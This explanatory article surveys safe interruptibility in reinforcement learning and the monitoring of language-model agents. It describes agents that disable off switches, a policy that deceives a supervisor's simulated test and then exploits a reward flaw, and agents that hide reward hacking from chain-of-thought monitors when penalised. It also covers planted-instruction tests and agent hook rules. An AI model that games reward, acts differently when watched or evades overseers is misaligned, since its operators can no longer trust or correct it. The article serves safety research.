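A learning agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule I for when to interrupt and any policy π_INT imposed during interruptions, the probability θ of interrupting when I calls for it can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. If the warehouse robot were safely interruptible, it would keep choosing outdoor work however often the operator had carried it back inside.

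An agent that maximizes its return given the interruptions does not meet this definition. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, which gives a return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also take a route through a second state for a reward of 1 per step, which gives a return of 2. But if the overseer interrupts it in the second state at least half of the time, and it gets no reward on those steps, the return from that route is at most 1.75. The agent then does better by staying in the first state. This avoids all further interruptions, but its return remains 0.2 below that of the best uninterrupted policy.

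The definition lets θ approach 1 gradually because the agent has to keep trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/√n is sufficient, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, an interruption has a 10% chance of failing on the hundredth visit and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth. These failure rates may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but this schedule is a poor specification for an emergency stop.

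### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Sarsa is a learning algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It differs from Q-learning in one term of the update. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, and Sarsa values it by the action that the agent actually takes there:

Q-learning target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next executed action

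Suppose an agent is one step away from the tile beside the lava. On that tile, its estimates are 0.9 for right, 0.6 for down and 0.5 for left, so it always proposes right, and a shield always executes left. The step onto the tile gives no reward, and γ = 0.9. The Q-learning target for this step uses the highest estimate, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the Sarsa target uses the estimate for the executed action, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a detour is worth 0.6, the Q-learning agent walks to the tile and the shield overrides it again, while the Sarsa agent takes the detour.

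Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to draw the next action a′ in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that was executed. In the example, this gives 0.81.

The result depends on leaving the shield out of the target. Including the action mask in the target, as is usual for a pre-shield, lowers it to 0.54. This is less than the value of the detour, so the Q-learning agent would avoid the tile too. An engineer therefore has to decide whether the agent should plan around the shield or learn as though it did not exist.

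Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They use it to dispute the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. The guarantee for this agent is weaker because it only requires the average shortfall over time to approach zero. It also depends on the agent planning as though it will carry out its own choices. An agent that included the interruptions in its plans could behave like the one in the counterexample above.

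### The modified-action model and its two incentives

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this work with the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s if the agent's policy is π

For the shield that replaces right with the least risky action, P_A assigns probability 0 to right, 0.3 to down and 0.7 to left. Because P_A takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe an overseer who checks what the policy would do in other states or inspects its activations. The same model covers changes to actions caused by worn motors or exploration noise.

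Langlois and Everitt identify two ways an agent could gain by avoiding changes to its actions. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the learning objective favours policies that steer towards states with less intervention, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it favours policies that trigger less intervention in a given state. A policy might choose actions that stay just inside a limit, or its network might come to look harmless to an overseer who inspects it. Both incentives are properties of the objective and imply nothing about what the agent wants.

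Which incentives arise depends on where P_A enters the learning rule. In the limit, Q-learning solves

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

P_A does not appear in this equation. The learner stores the executed action with its real consequences, so overrides change how often the agent experiences each action but not the value the estimate approaches. The repaired version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, draws a′ from π. P_A is absent from its equation too, and the solution is the same as for Q-learning.

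Standard Sarsa, which the paper calls empirical Sarsa, draws a′ from P_A, so later overrides lower the value of the states that lead to them. But the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), which is the value of a if it is executed, so an override of the current action does not affect the choice. Empirical Sarsa therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

Direct reward maximisation, as in evolution strategies, tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most reward. The total reward includes the effect of every override, now or later, so both incentives are present.

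Empirical Sarsa can also fail to settle on any policy. In Langlois and Everitt's example, an agent can stop and receive 2, or wait, receive 1 and choose again. A third action gives a reward of −2 and ends the episode, and the overseer forces it only if the policy is certain to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting once and then stopping is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, more than the 2 for stopping immediately. But if the agent always waits, the overseer steps in and waiting is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. A policy that randomizes between stopping and waiting is not stable either, because waiting is still worth more than 2.

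### Cheating under simulated oversight

To test the predictions, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one. The environment randomly reverses this choice 10% of the time, so the agent gains experience of both. In either task, the agent can do the work as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort.

| Task | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
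|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor runs its policy on the simulated one. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces an abort in the real task. Langlois and Everitt trained agents with four algorithms, running each one 100 times for 10 million steps. The evolution strategy, UH-CMA-ES, repeatedly samples variations of a policy and moves towards the ones with the highest total reward. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy. The table's last column is calculated from the rules and the final policies.

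| Algorithm | Chosen task | In simulation | In the real task | Expected reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The intended policy, which chooses the real task and completes both, would earn 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do far worse because they credit each forced abort to the abort action. The −3 therefore never lowers the value of exploiting, which stays at 3 from the few times it was not interrupted. Empirical Sarsa does learn that the real task tends to end in an abort, and it switches to the simulation, where nobody intervenes.

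The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well when the supervisor tests it and exploits the flaw when the task is real. Finding it took orders of magnitude more training data. An operator who compared the agents by reward alone would choose this one, even though it deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flawed reward function obvious. This argument is convincing in a test environment, where somebody is looking for flaws.

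### The off switch and the whisky

Two more tasks, adapted from grid worlds by Leike and colleagues, show the downside of ignoring overrides. In the first, the route to the goal crosses a tile where a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky is between the agent and the goal. Moving over it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one 90% of the time, usually leading it away from the goal.

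| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the whisky task and the off-switch task correctly. Q-learning values the state after the whisky as if the agent will still control every move, so it treats the drink as reward with no downside. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the stumbling that follows the whisky, but it accounts for the off switch in the same way, so it fails that task. Virtual Sarsa was also unstable on the off-switch task, where individual runs switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt give the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another.

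An engineer can get the desired behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action the learner stores. If it stores the drunken agent's proposed actions, the stumbling looks like a property of the environment, and Q-learning avoids the whisky. For the off switch, the learner stores the executed actions as before. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it fails for the supervisor who runs the policy in simulation. Storing the proposed action with a penalty, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend, therefore teaches even a Q-learning agent to respond to overrides.

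### What the proofs assume

The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every state and action. They also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. If a shield always blocks the move "right" in the state beside the lava, the agent never executes that move there, so Q-learning is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

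Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the end of training. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptions change the agent's history, which may lead some agents to learn differently. For example, the warehouse robot completes fewer outdoor trips, so its estimates for outdoor work improve more slowly. In a neural network, states share parameters, so a change in the mix of experience can also alter the estimates for states where nobody intervened.

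Many current systems use policy-based algorithms such as PPO. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this kind, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment was more likely to execute actions to which the policy gave lower probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored this change, always proposing the best action, and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals between the best two actions and earned −0.54, less than Q-learning and Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

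Another objection is to how Langlois and Everitt derive the two incentives. They use influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables affect a decision and its reward. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) question whether such analysis is reliable, and list Langlois and Everitt's work among its applications. Their example is a recommendation system trained to maximise predicted clicks. The graph suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its users' opinions. But if engineers fitted the click predictor to past user data, the system's policy does depend on how users respond to its recommendations, and the original graph does not show this. The objection does not affect the equations or the experimental results, but it is a reason not to conclude from a diagram alone that a new system lacks these incentives.

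Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. This definition suggests a more direct check for whether an agent has adapted to overrides. An engineer can train the agent once with overrides and once without, then compare the two policies. The comparison has to include training because a policy with fixed parameters generally doesn't adapt. Overriding such a policy in deployment does not teach it to resist, though the policy keeps whatever it learned earlier.

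### Learning to avoid interventions

Other researchers treat each intervention as evidence of a mistake and train the agent to need fewer interventions rather than to be indifferent to them. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) ask when this produces an agent that can do its task. They study emergency stops, which end the episode without showing the agent a better action. The learner has no access to the task reward, only to the stops and a prior policy π₀, typically one trained to imitate demonstrations.

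Let φ(s, a) be the probability of a stop after action a in state s, and let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on that pair. The policy's intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) · φ(s, a) over all pairs. The possible values of d form a polytope, and the policies with the lowest rate make up one of its faces, ranging from a single corner to a large flat side. The face contains only the best policy if the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, but it contains many policies, some of them useless, if the overseer stops only one bad action in one state.

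Pronovost and colleagues call an overseer's interventions informative if all the policies on this face earn similar task rewards. When they do not, the learner needs some other way to choose among them. Their method, RIFT, uses the prior policy and maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)))]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies give the same action probabilities and grows as they move apart. The weight ω sets how strongly the prior counts. For a single decision, the solution is

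π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(−φ(a)/ω)

Suppose that beside the lava the prior assigns probabilities of 0.5 to moving right, 0.3 to down and 0.2 to left, and the overseer always stops moves to the right. With ω = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35. As ω approaches 0, the probabilities approach 0, 0.6 and 0.4, the same as under an action mask. RLIF, an earlier method, learns from the stops alone, so its training signal doesn't favor down over left.

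### Results with deep networks

Pronovost and colleagues trained neural networks in three simulated environments: a lunar lander, a running robot and a walking robot. A well-trained policy acted as the overseer and stopped the agent whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF, especially when the margin was wide and the stops gave the agent little information.

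The researchers measured success with the interventions switched off, so an agent could not score well by relying on the overseer to catch its mistakes. The table shows the lander's success rates when the stops were late or unreliable.

| Stops during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time and correct | 62–66% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 90% of justified stops missed at each step | 45% | 99% |
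| 99% of justified stops missed at each step | 20% | 95% |
| A needless stop in about 90% of episodes | 67% | 91% |
| A needless stop in about 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures vary a lot between runs, with confidence intervals of up to ±25 percentage points. RIFT's tolerance of missed stops is not very surprising, because the overseer can intervene at any step. If a dangerous approach lasts 20 steps and the overseer has a 90% chance of missing the danger at each one, the probability of stopping it is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Needless stops do more damage because they end the episode early, so the agent gets little experience of landing.

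The effect of a stop on learning also depends on whether the code records it as termination or truncation. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for a stop to zero but marked the episode as terminated, with no later value. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore mark the episode as truncated, so that the target includes the estimated value of the next state. If that value is 20 and γ = 0.99, a stop with a penalty of 1 has a target of −1 + 19.8 = 18.8 under truncation and −1 under termination. The termination target makes almost any behaviour that avoids stops look better than finishing the task.

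RIFT depends on a prior policy that contains information about the task. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues trained the prior on only the stops. This prior succeeded in nearly half of all episodes, and RIFT barely improved on it. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies with the fewest interventions is best for every possible task. All the overseers were programs, so the experiments do not show how well RIFT works with a person who gets tired or changes standards.

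### When fewer interventions mean safer behaviour

In one of the lander experiments, the overseer stopped the craft only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground and never landing. The adversarial state incentive predicts this outcome, though here the training objective explicitly rewarded it. The Road Runner agent is a more worrying case, because it found a corner where its Blocker did not react, and so avoided the block while still causing the catastrophe.

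Another overseer monitored only the lander's horizontal movement. RIFT landed in most episodes, but when it failed, the lander crashed into the ground, which the overseer's rule did not cover. An operator who counted interventions would not have noticed these crashes.

The number of interventions is roughly the number of unsafe episodes times the share that the overseer catches, plus false alarms. Suppose an overseer who catches 90% of unsafe episodes intervenes in 90 out of 1,000 episodes and misses 10 unsafe ones. After the agent trains further, the overseer intervenes in only 40. The table gives two possible explanations for the drop, ignoring false alarms.

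| Explanation | Unsafe episodes | Share caught | Interventions | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has improved | 44 | 90% | 40 | 4 |
| The agent has moved to situations the overseer misses | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

The intervention count cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but a careful review of 100 randomly chosen episodes without an intervention probably can. The reviewer would find about six unsafe episodes under the second explanation and most likely none or one under the first. The reviewer needs more time or a better view than the original overseer had, such as a recording from another sensor, because the same check would miss the same unsafe episodes.

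A fall in interventions is more reassuring if the task success rate doesn't drop when nobody intervenes and the agent still visits the situations where it used to need help, neither of which would be true of the hovering lander.

### When the shield is removed

Langlois and Everitt warn that a policy should not learn to rely on a supervisor's overrides if they occur only during training. An agent trained directly to maximise reward may learn to do this. For example, if a shield always brakes before a bend, a driving agent loses nothing by approaching at full speed and may save time. If the shield is then removed, the same policy drives the car off the road.

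Q-learning avoids this error in principle, because it values each action as though nobody will step in. If the agent has experienced what happens when it moves right when it is next to the lava, it stops proposing that move, and the shield becomes unnecessary there. But a perfect shield prevents that experience, so the agent may keep proposing to move right half of the time. Removing a shield that substitutes the least risky action would then raise the chance of ending in lava from 0.019 to 0.114.

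The simulated-oversight experiment implies the same thing. If the supervisor were removed, the Q-learning policy would exploit the flaw in both tasks and earn 2.8 per episode instead of −2.6, so the operator would immediately see reward rise sharply.

The Atari and quadrotor experiments provide some evidence of such dependence. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents kept causing catastrophes once penalties replaced blocking. The quadrotor shield still changed 86% of some trained PPO agents' actions. This kind of rate measures how often the shield changes the policy's actions in the states the agent visits with the shield on. It may underestimate the danger of removing the shield, because one uncorrected action can take the agent into states it has never seen.

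RIFT's 99% success rate on the lander is the most encouraging result because the researchers measured it without interventions. However, the overseer had used emergency stops, so the agent experienced the start of each mistake before the episode ended. A shield that replaces actions before they are executed would have kept the agent from experiencing the mistakes at all.

An engineer who plans to remove a shield should therefore first run the policy without it in a simulator, starting many episodes in states where the shield has intervened. If 300 independent runs produce no accident, the accident rate under those conditions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an accident.

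## Monitoring points in language-model agents and their training runs

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it access to tools, such as web search or a command line. At each step, the model receives text, writes reasoning and requests a tool call. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next step. This is the same cycle of observing, choosing and acting as in the lava grid, so an overseer can attach code at similar points.

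| Reinforcement learning loop | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Observation | The context: instructions, messages so far and earlier tool results |
| Available actions | The tools the model may call |
| Policy internals | Activations and, loosely, the written reasoning |
| Proposed action | The tool call the model requests |
| Executed action | The tool call the program runs |
| Next observation | The tool's result, added to the context |
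| Reward | A grader's score, during training only |

The mapping is inexact in several places. The context contains the agent's own earlier output as well as data from outside, so a wrong conclusion the model writes at step 3 is part of its observation at every later step. Actions also vary in size. Training algorithms usually treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, while an overseer usually checks complete tool calls, which can range from reading a single file to starting a program that runs for hours.

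The list of tools is a poor guide to what the agent can do. Masking "right" in the lava grid prevents that move, but removing a file-deletion tool does not prevent deletion if the agent still has a command line. The written reasoning is the least exact of these parallels. A monitor can read it without a probe, but the reasoning may leave out things that influenced the choice.

### One deletion request at four hooks

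Dapr Agents is an open-source framework for building language-model agents. Its documentation, *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop*, describes how engineers can run their own functions before and after each model call and each tool call. A function can let the step proceed, rewrite its content, skip it and supply a result, deny it, or ask a person for approval, though not every option is available at every point.

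Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's drafts, stored in `reports/drafts-2025`, and the model proposes deleting all of `reports`.

| Hook | What the function receives | What it can do about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The messages and settings for the call | Add a warning, change the list of tools, or refuse the call |
| After the model call | The model's reply | Log or rewrite the reply |
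| Before the tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Correct the path, deny the deletion, or wait for approval |
| After the tool call | Nothing yet, because Dapr does not run this hook | Nothing |

Before the model call, a function could add a message that the final reports must stay. This makes a bad proposal less likely but does not prevent one, like a warning about lava in the observation. After the model call, a denial has no effect in Dapr because the model has already replied. The place to stop the deletion is before the tool call:

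```python
def check_deletion(ctx):
    if ctx.step_name != "delete_files":
        return Proceed()
    path = ctx.payload["path"]
    if not is_inside(path, "reports/drafts-2025"):
        return Deny(reason="Only the 2025 drafts may go.")
    return RequireApproval(timeout_seconds=3600,
                           instructions=f"Delete {path}?")
```

The function denies the request for the whole folder, and the model receives a message giving the reason. If the model then proposes the correct folder, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. If nobody answers within an hour, Dapr rejects the call.

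After the tool call, a check could compare the number of deleted files with the number the person expected. Dapr has reserved a slot for such checks, but a function registered there does nothing. An engineer can instead put the check in the tool itself, or run it before the next model call, when the result is among the messages. Checking before the next model call also lets the engineer deal with hostile text in a tool result. Dapr's documentation treats web search results as untrusted, and its example encloses them in labels and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside.

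Dapr runs the functions in the order the engineer registered them and stops at the first one that returns anything other than "proceed". If a function that only tidies up file paths comes before the approval check and rewrites the path, the approval check never runs.

After a crash, Dapr may replay the functions that run before a tool call, so they must give the same answer each time and cannot consult an outside service. Functions that run around a model call can consult one, because Dapr records the outcome, but they cannot wait for human approval. An engineer who wants a language model to judge the deletion and a person to approve it therefore has to put the two checks in different places.

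### HiSentinel: allowing, redirecting or pausing an action

Rules can protect a folder, but they don't catch most programming mistakes, such as editing the wrong function or guessing at a detail the user left out. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) presents HiSentinel, a small language model that checks each action a coding agent proposes. HiSentinel allows the action, redirects the agent with a suggested correction, or pauses to ask a person for information or permission.

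Zhao and colleagues check actions before execution because errors often become visible too late for the agent to recover. They cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and could not recover after about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

HiSentinel has to judge an action before there is a result, so Zhao and colleagues trained it on recorded runs, in which the result was known. They collected 6,923 decision points and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label most of them as "allow", "redirect" or "pause" under guidelines written by people. The labels depend on whether an intervention would help complete the task. An imperfect action gets "allow" if the agent is already correcting it. Human auditors rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions.

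A larger model, the teacher, then learned to predict whether an intervention was right from the context, the action and the recorded future. HiSentinel is the student and receives only the context and the action. It learns from the labels and, in some cases, from the teacher's probabilities:

loss = −log p(correct label) + λ · m · D(teacher ‖ student)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the teacher's influence. The factor m is 1 if the teacher is right and the recorded future makes it more confident in the right answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right answer is to intervene. If adding the recorded future raises the teacher's probability for that answer from 0.6 to 0.9, HiSentinel's probability moves towards 0.9. If it lowers the teacher's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, HiSentinel learns from the label alone. A separate module writes the feedback, and training that module does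 not affect the decisions.

Zhao and colleagues tested HiSentinel with three coding agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, whose tasks omit important details to test whether an agent asks for them. The table shows the share of tasks completed with the larger of HiSentinel's two versions (1.7 billion parameters).

| Coding agent | SWE-bench, alone | With HiSentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | With HiSentinel |
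|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The SWE-bench gains are seven, five and three tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, HiSentinel turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. If HiSentinel had no effect, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The three-task gain for Sonnet is too small to distinguish from chance.

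Another result suggests even more caution, because more than half of the original gain disappeared without any change to the model or its training. When Zhao and colleagues stored and reused parts of HiSentinel's computation to save time, small numerical differences changed 13 of 896 otherwise identical decisions, and Qwen3-Coder completed 18 tasks instead of 22.

The quality of HiSentinel's interventions is more convincing. In the SWE-bench run with Qwen3-Coder, Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. A competing method that gave feedback every five steps intervened 284 times, but only three of those interventions were helpful, and the agent completed five fewer tasks than it did alone. HiSentinel's gains therefore did not come from intervening more often. Missed interventions did more damage than unnecessary ones, since a coding agent can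 sometimes recognise bad advice and continue.

HiSentinel is less accurate outside its training data. Its macro F1 was 82 out of 100 on new examples from its own dataset. On another dataset of failed runs, it identified the exact step of the decisive error in only 9.8% of cases. On a third, where the task is to judge whether a program-related run is safe, its balanced accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. HiSentinel is designed to help agents complete more tasks, and there is little evidence that it would catch a dangerous action. It also increased average token use with Qwen3-Coder from 0.29 to 0.43 million per SWE-bench task.

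### Inserting text into the reasoning

HiSentinel intervenes after the agent has proposed an action. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) presents a way to intervene earlier, while the model is still reasoning. A program checks the most recent tokens for a trigger and, when it finds one, appends a prepared sentence. The model then continues as if it had written that sentence. Like an edit to activations, the added sentence changes the computation that leads to the action, but a person can read it.

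The program can insert text at the start of the model's reasoning, at the end, or when a word such as "wait" appears. Before a deletion, for example, it could insert "I should check that this folder contains only drafts." In one experiment, the user wanted a travel plan without commas, and the program added a first-person reminder of that condition to the model's reasoning.

On about 500 prompts with conditions that a program can check, such sentences raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points in four models. A second test placed an unrelated instruction in the data the model was processing, much as a hostile tool result might. The table shows how often the models ignored this instruction.

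| Model | Ordinary prompt | Inserted sentence | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

The combination worked best for every model, and performance on the main task barely changed. The inserted sentence alone was not always better than a reminder in the prompt, which did equally well for one model and better for another. Even in the best case, the model followed a third of the planted instructions, so the method cannot replace a check on the tool call.

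The largest effect was on harmful requests, of which three models based on DeepSeek R1 initially refused fewer than 20%. Adding a sentence that described the model as helpful, respectful and honest raised refusals by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered almost as many harmless questions as before. Longer safety instructions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

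Inserting text at the start of the reasoning worked better than inserting it in the middle or at the end, possibly because a model is harder to redirect once it has been reasoning in one direction. This limits what the results show about monitoring, because a sentence that the program adds at the start of every answer does not respond to anything the model has written. In a smaller experiment, a second language model read and revised the reasoning, which sometimes worked better but required more computation.

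The method requires access to the reasoning as the model writes it, which most providers of closed models do not offer. Providers have reason to be careful, because an attacker could insert text that weakens the model's safeguards. A program that uses the method should mark its insertions in the log. Otherwise a monitor might mistake an inserted sentence, such as "I should check that this folder contains only drafts", for the model's own caution.

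### What written reasoning reveals

A monitor of written reasoning (chain of thought) is usually another language model that reads the text for signs of misconduct. One target is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that agents found more complex hacks as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, and that people had to look for these hacks by hand. In coding tasks, monitors detected more reward hacking when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions and outputs.

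In the deletion request, for example, the command to delete `reports` looks the same whether the model misread the folder's name or is trying to remove a failing test. Only the model's reasoning, which it produces before the command runs, might distinguish the two.

The reasoning can also omit what influenced the model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hints in the prompt changed a model's answer but never appeared in its reasoning. It also cites evidence that models find it harder to evade a monitor when they need the written steps to solve the task. A monitor is therefore more reliable for long calculations or plans than for an action that the model could choose without writing anything.

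### Why rewarding good reasoning can hide bad behaviour

A monitor that recognises bad reasoning can be used to penalise it during training, but the model can avoid the penalty by changing only what it writes. Suppose that passing a test earns 1, honest work passes 60% of the time, cheating always passes, and the monitor subtracts 0.8 when the reasoning mentions cheating. Honest work then earns 0.6 on average, cheating openly earns 0.2, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1.

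| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheat and write about it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheat and write nothing about it | 1 | 1 |

If the monitor's alarms carry no penalty, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the written reasoning mentions it, so training doesn't favor hiding it. Adding a penalty makes silent cheating earn the most, so the number of alarms falls while the cheating continues. Baker and colleagues found that training against such a monitor can encourage models to conceal reward hacking. Langlois and Everitt describe the same incentive to look harmless to an overseer, but for the policy rather than the written reasoning.

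Laboratories therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the graders, the programs that compute the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, but disclosed that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

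Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer episodes for Opus 4.6.

All of these cases lacked a check on the input to the reward function. An engineer can build one simply by adding a random string to the reasoning in some test episodes and searching for it in everything the grader receives. If the reasoning were accidentally connected to the grader, running this test after every change to the training code would have a good chance of catching it early.

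### Training a model to disclose influences

Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes one reason to hide information, but it doesn't make the reasoning informative. Fu and colleagues tested whether training can make it informative. They wrote each task in two versions, one plain and one with an addition that might change the answer. The additions were relevant facts, suggested answers, pressure to give a wrong answer on purpose, and incentives to deceive. The monitor had to determine from the reasoning whether the addition had influenced the answer.

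This is hard to score because the model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose the addition raises the share of target answers, the answers it pushes towards, from 20% to 80%. In 100 runs with the addition, there are 80 target answers, of which at least 60 would not have occurred without it. If the monitor reports an influence in 48 of the 80, all 48 could be among those 60, for a detection rate of 80%. But 20 of the 48 could also be among the other answers, which leaves 28 out of 60, or 47%. In symbols, with t for the share of target answers that the monitor reports and R for the smallest share that the addition must have caused:

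(t + R − 1) / R ≤ true detection rate ≤ t / R

Here t = 0.6 and R = 0.75. A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. Earlier evaluations used only the upper limit, which can make a monitor look better than it is.

Fu and colleagues compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates texts written by a copy of itself that had private instructions to describe the addition's role. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own text, and the copy with the private instructions rates each token. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on judgements of whether the final answer is the target answer and whether the reasoning openly attributes that answer to the addition.

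| Final answer | Reasoning attributes it to the addition | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | +4 | −2 |
| Another answer | −2 | 0 |

The next table shows the results with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the monitor. The score, out of 100, is the lower limit on the detection rate multiplied by the share of other answers for which the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

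| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36.6 | 50.6 | 61.6 | 45.8 |

The score rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, or in all 27 with the upper limit. The gains for Qwen3.5-9B were small, and scores on some individual tasks fell. None of the three monitors had supplied the rewards, so the trained models had not simply learned to satisfy one judge.

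The reinforcement learning reward can have the troubling side effect of favouring deception over honesty. In the deception tasks, the target answer is the deceptive one. An honest answer earns 0, while a deceptive answer earns 4 if the reasoning discloses the motive and −2 if it doesn't. If q is the probability of disclosure, the average reward for deceiving is 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2, so training favours deception once q exceeds one third. An engineer would need to limit the method to harmless additions or offset the incentive with a separate reward for honest answers.

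In an example by Fu and colleagues, training made a model's deception easier to detect but did not make the model more honest. The model had to advertise an app that secretly collects data, under pressure to increase downloads. Before training, it rejected deception in its reasoning but promoted the app as private in its answer. After training with any of the three methods, it still promoted the app as private, but its reasoning connected this to the downloads. The monitors then recognised the motive in every sample, compared with at most one in four before. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the improvement holds when a model is told to conceal its motives.

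### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

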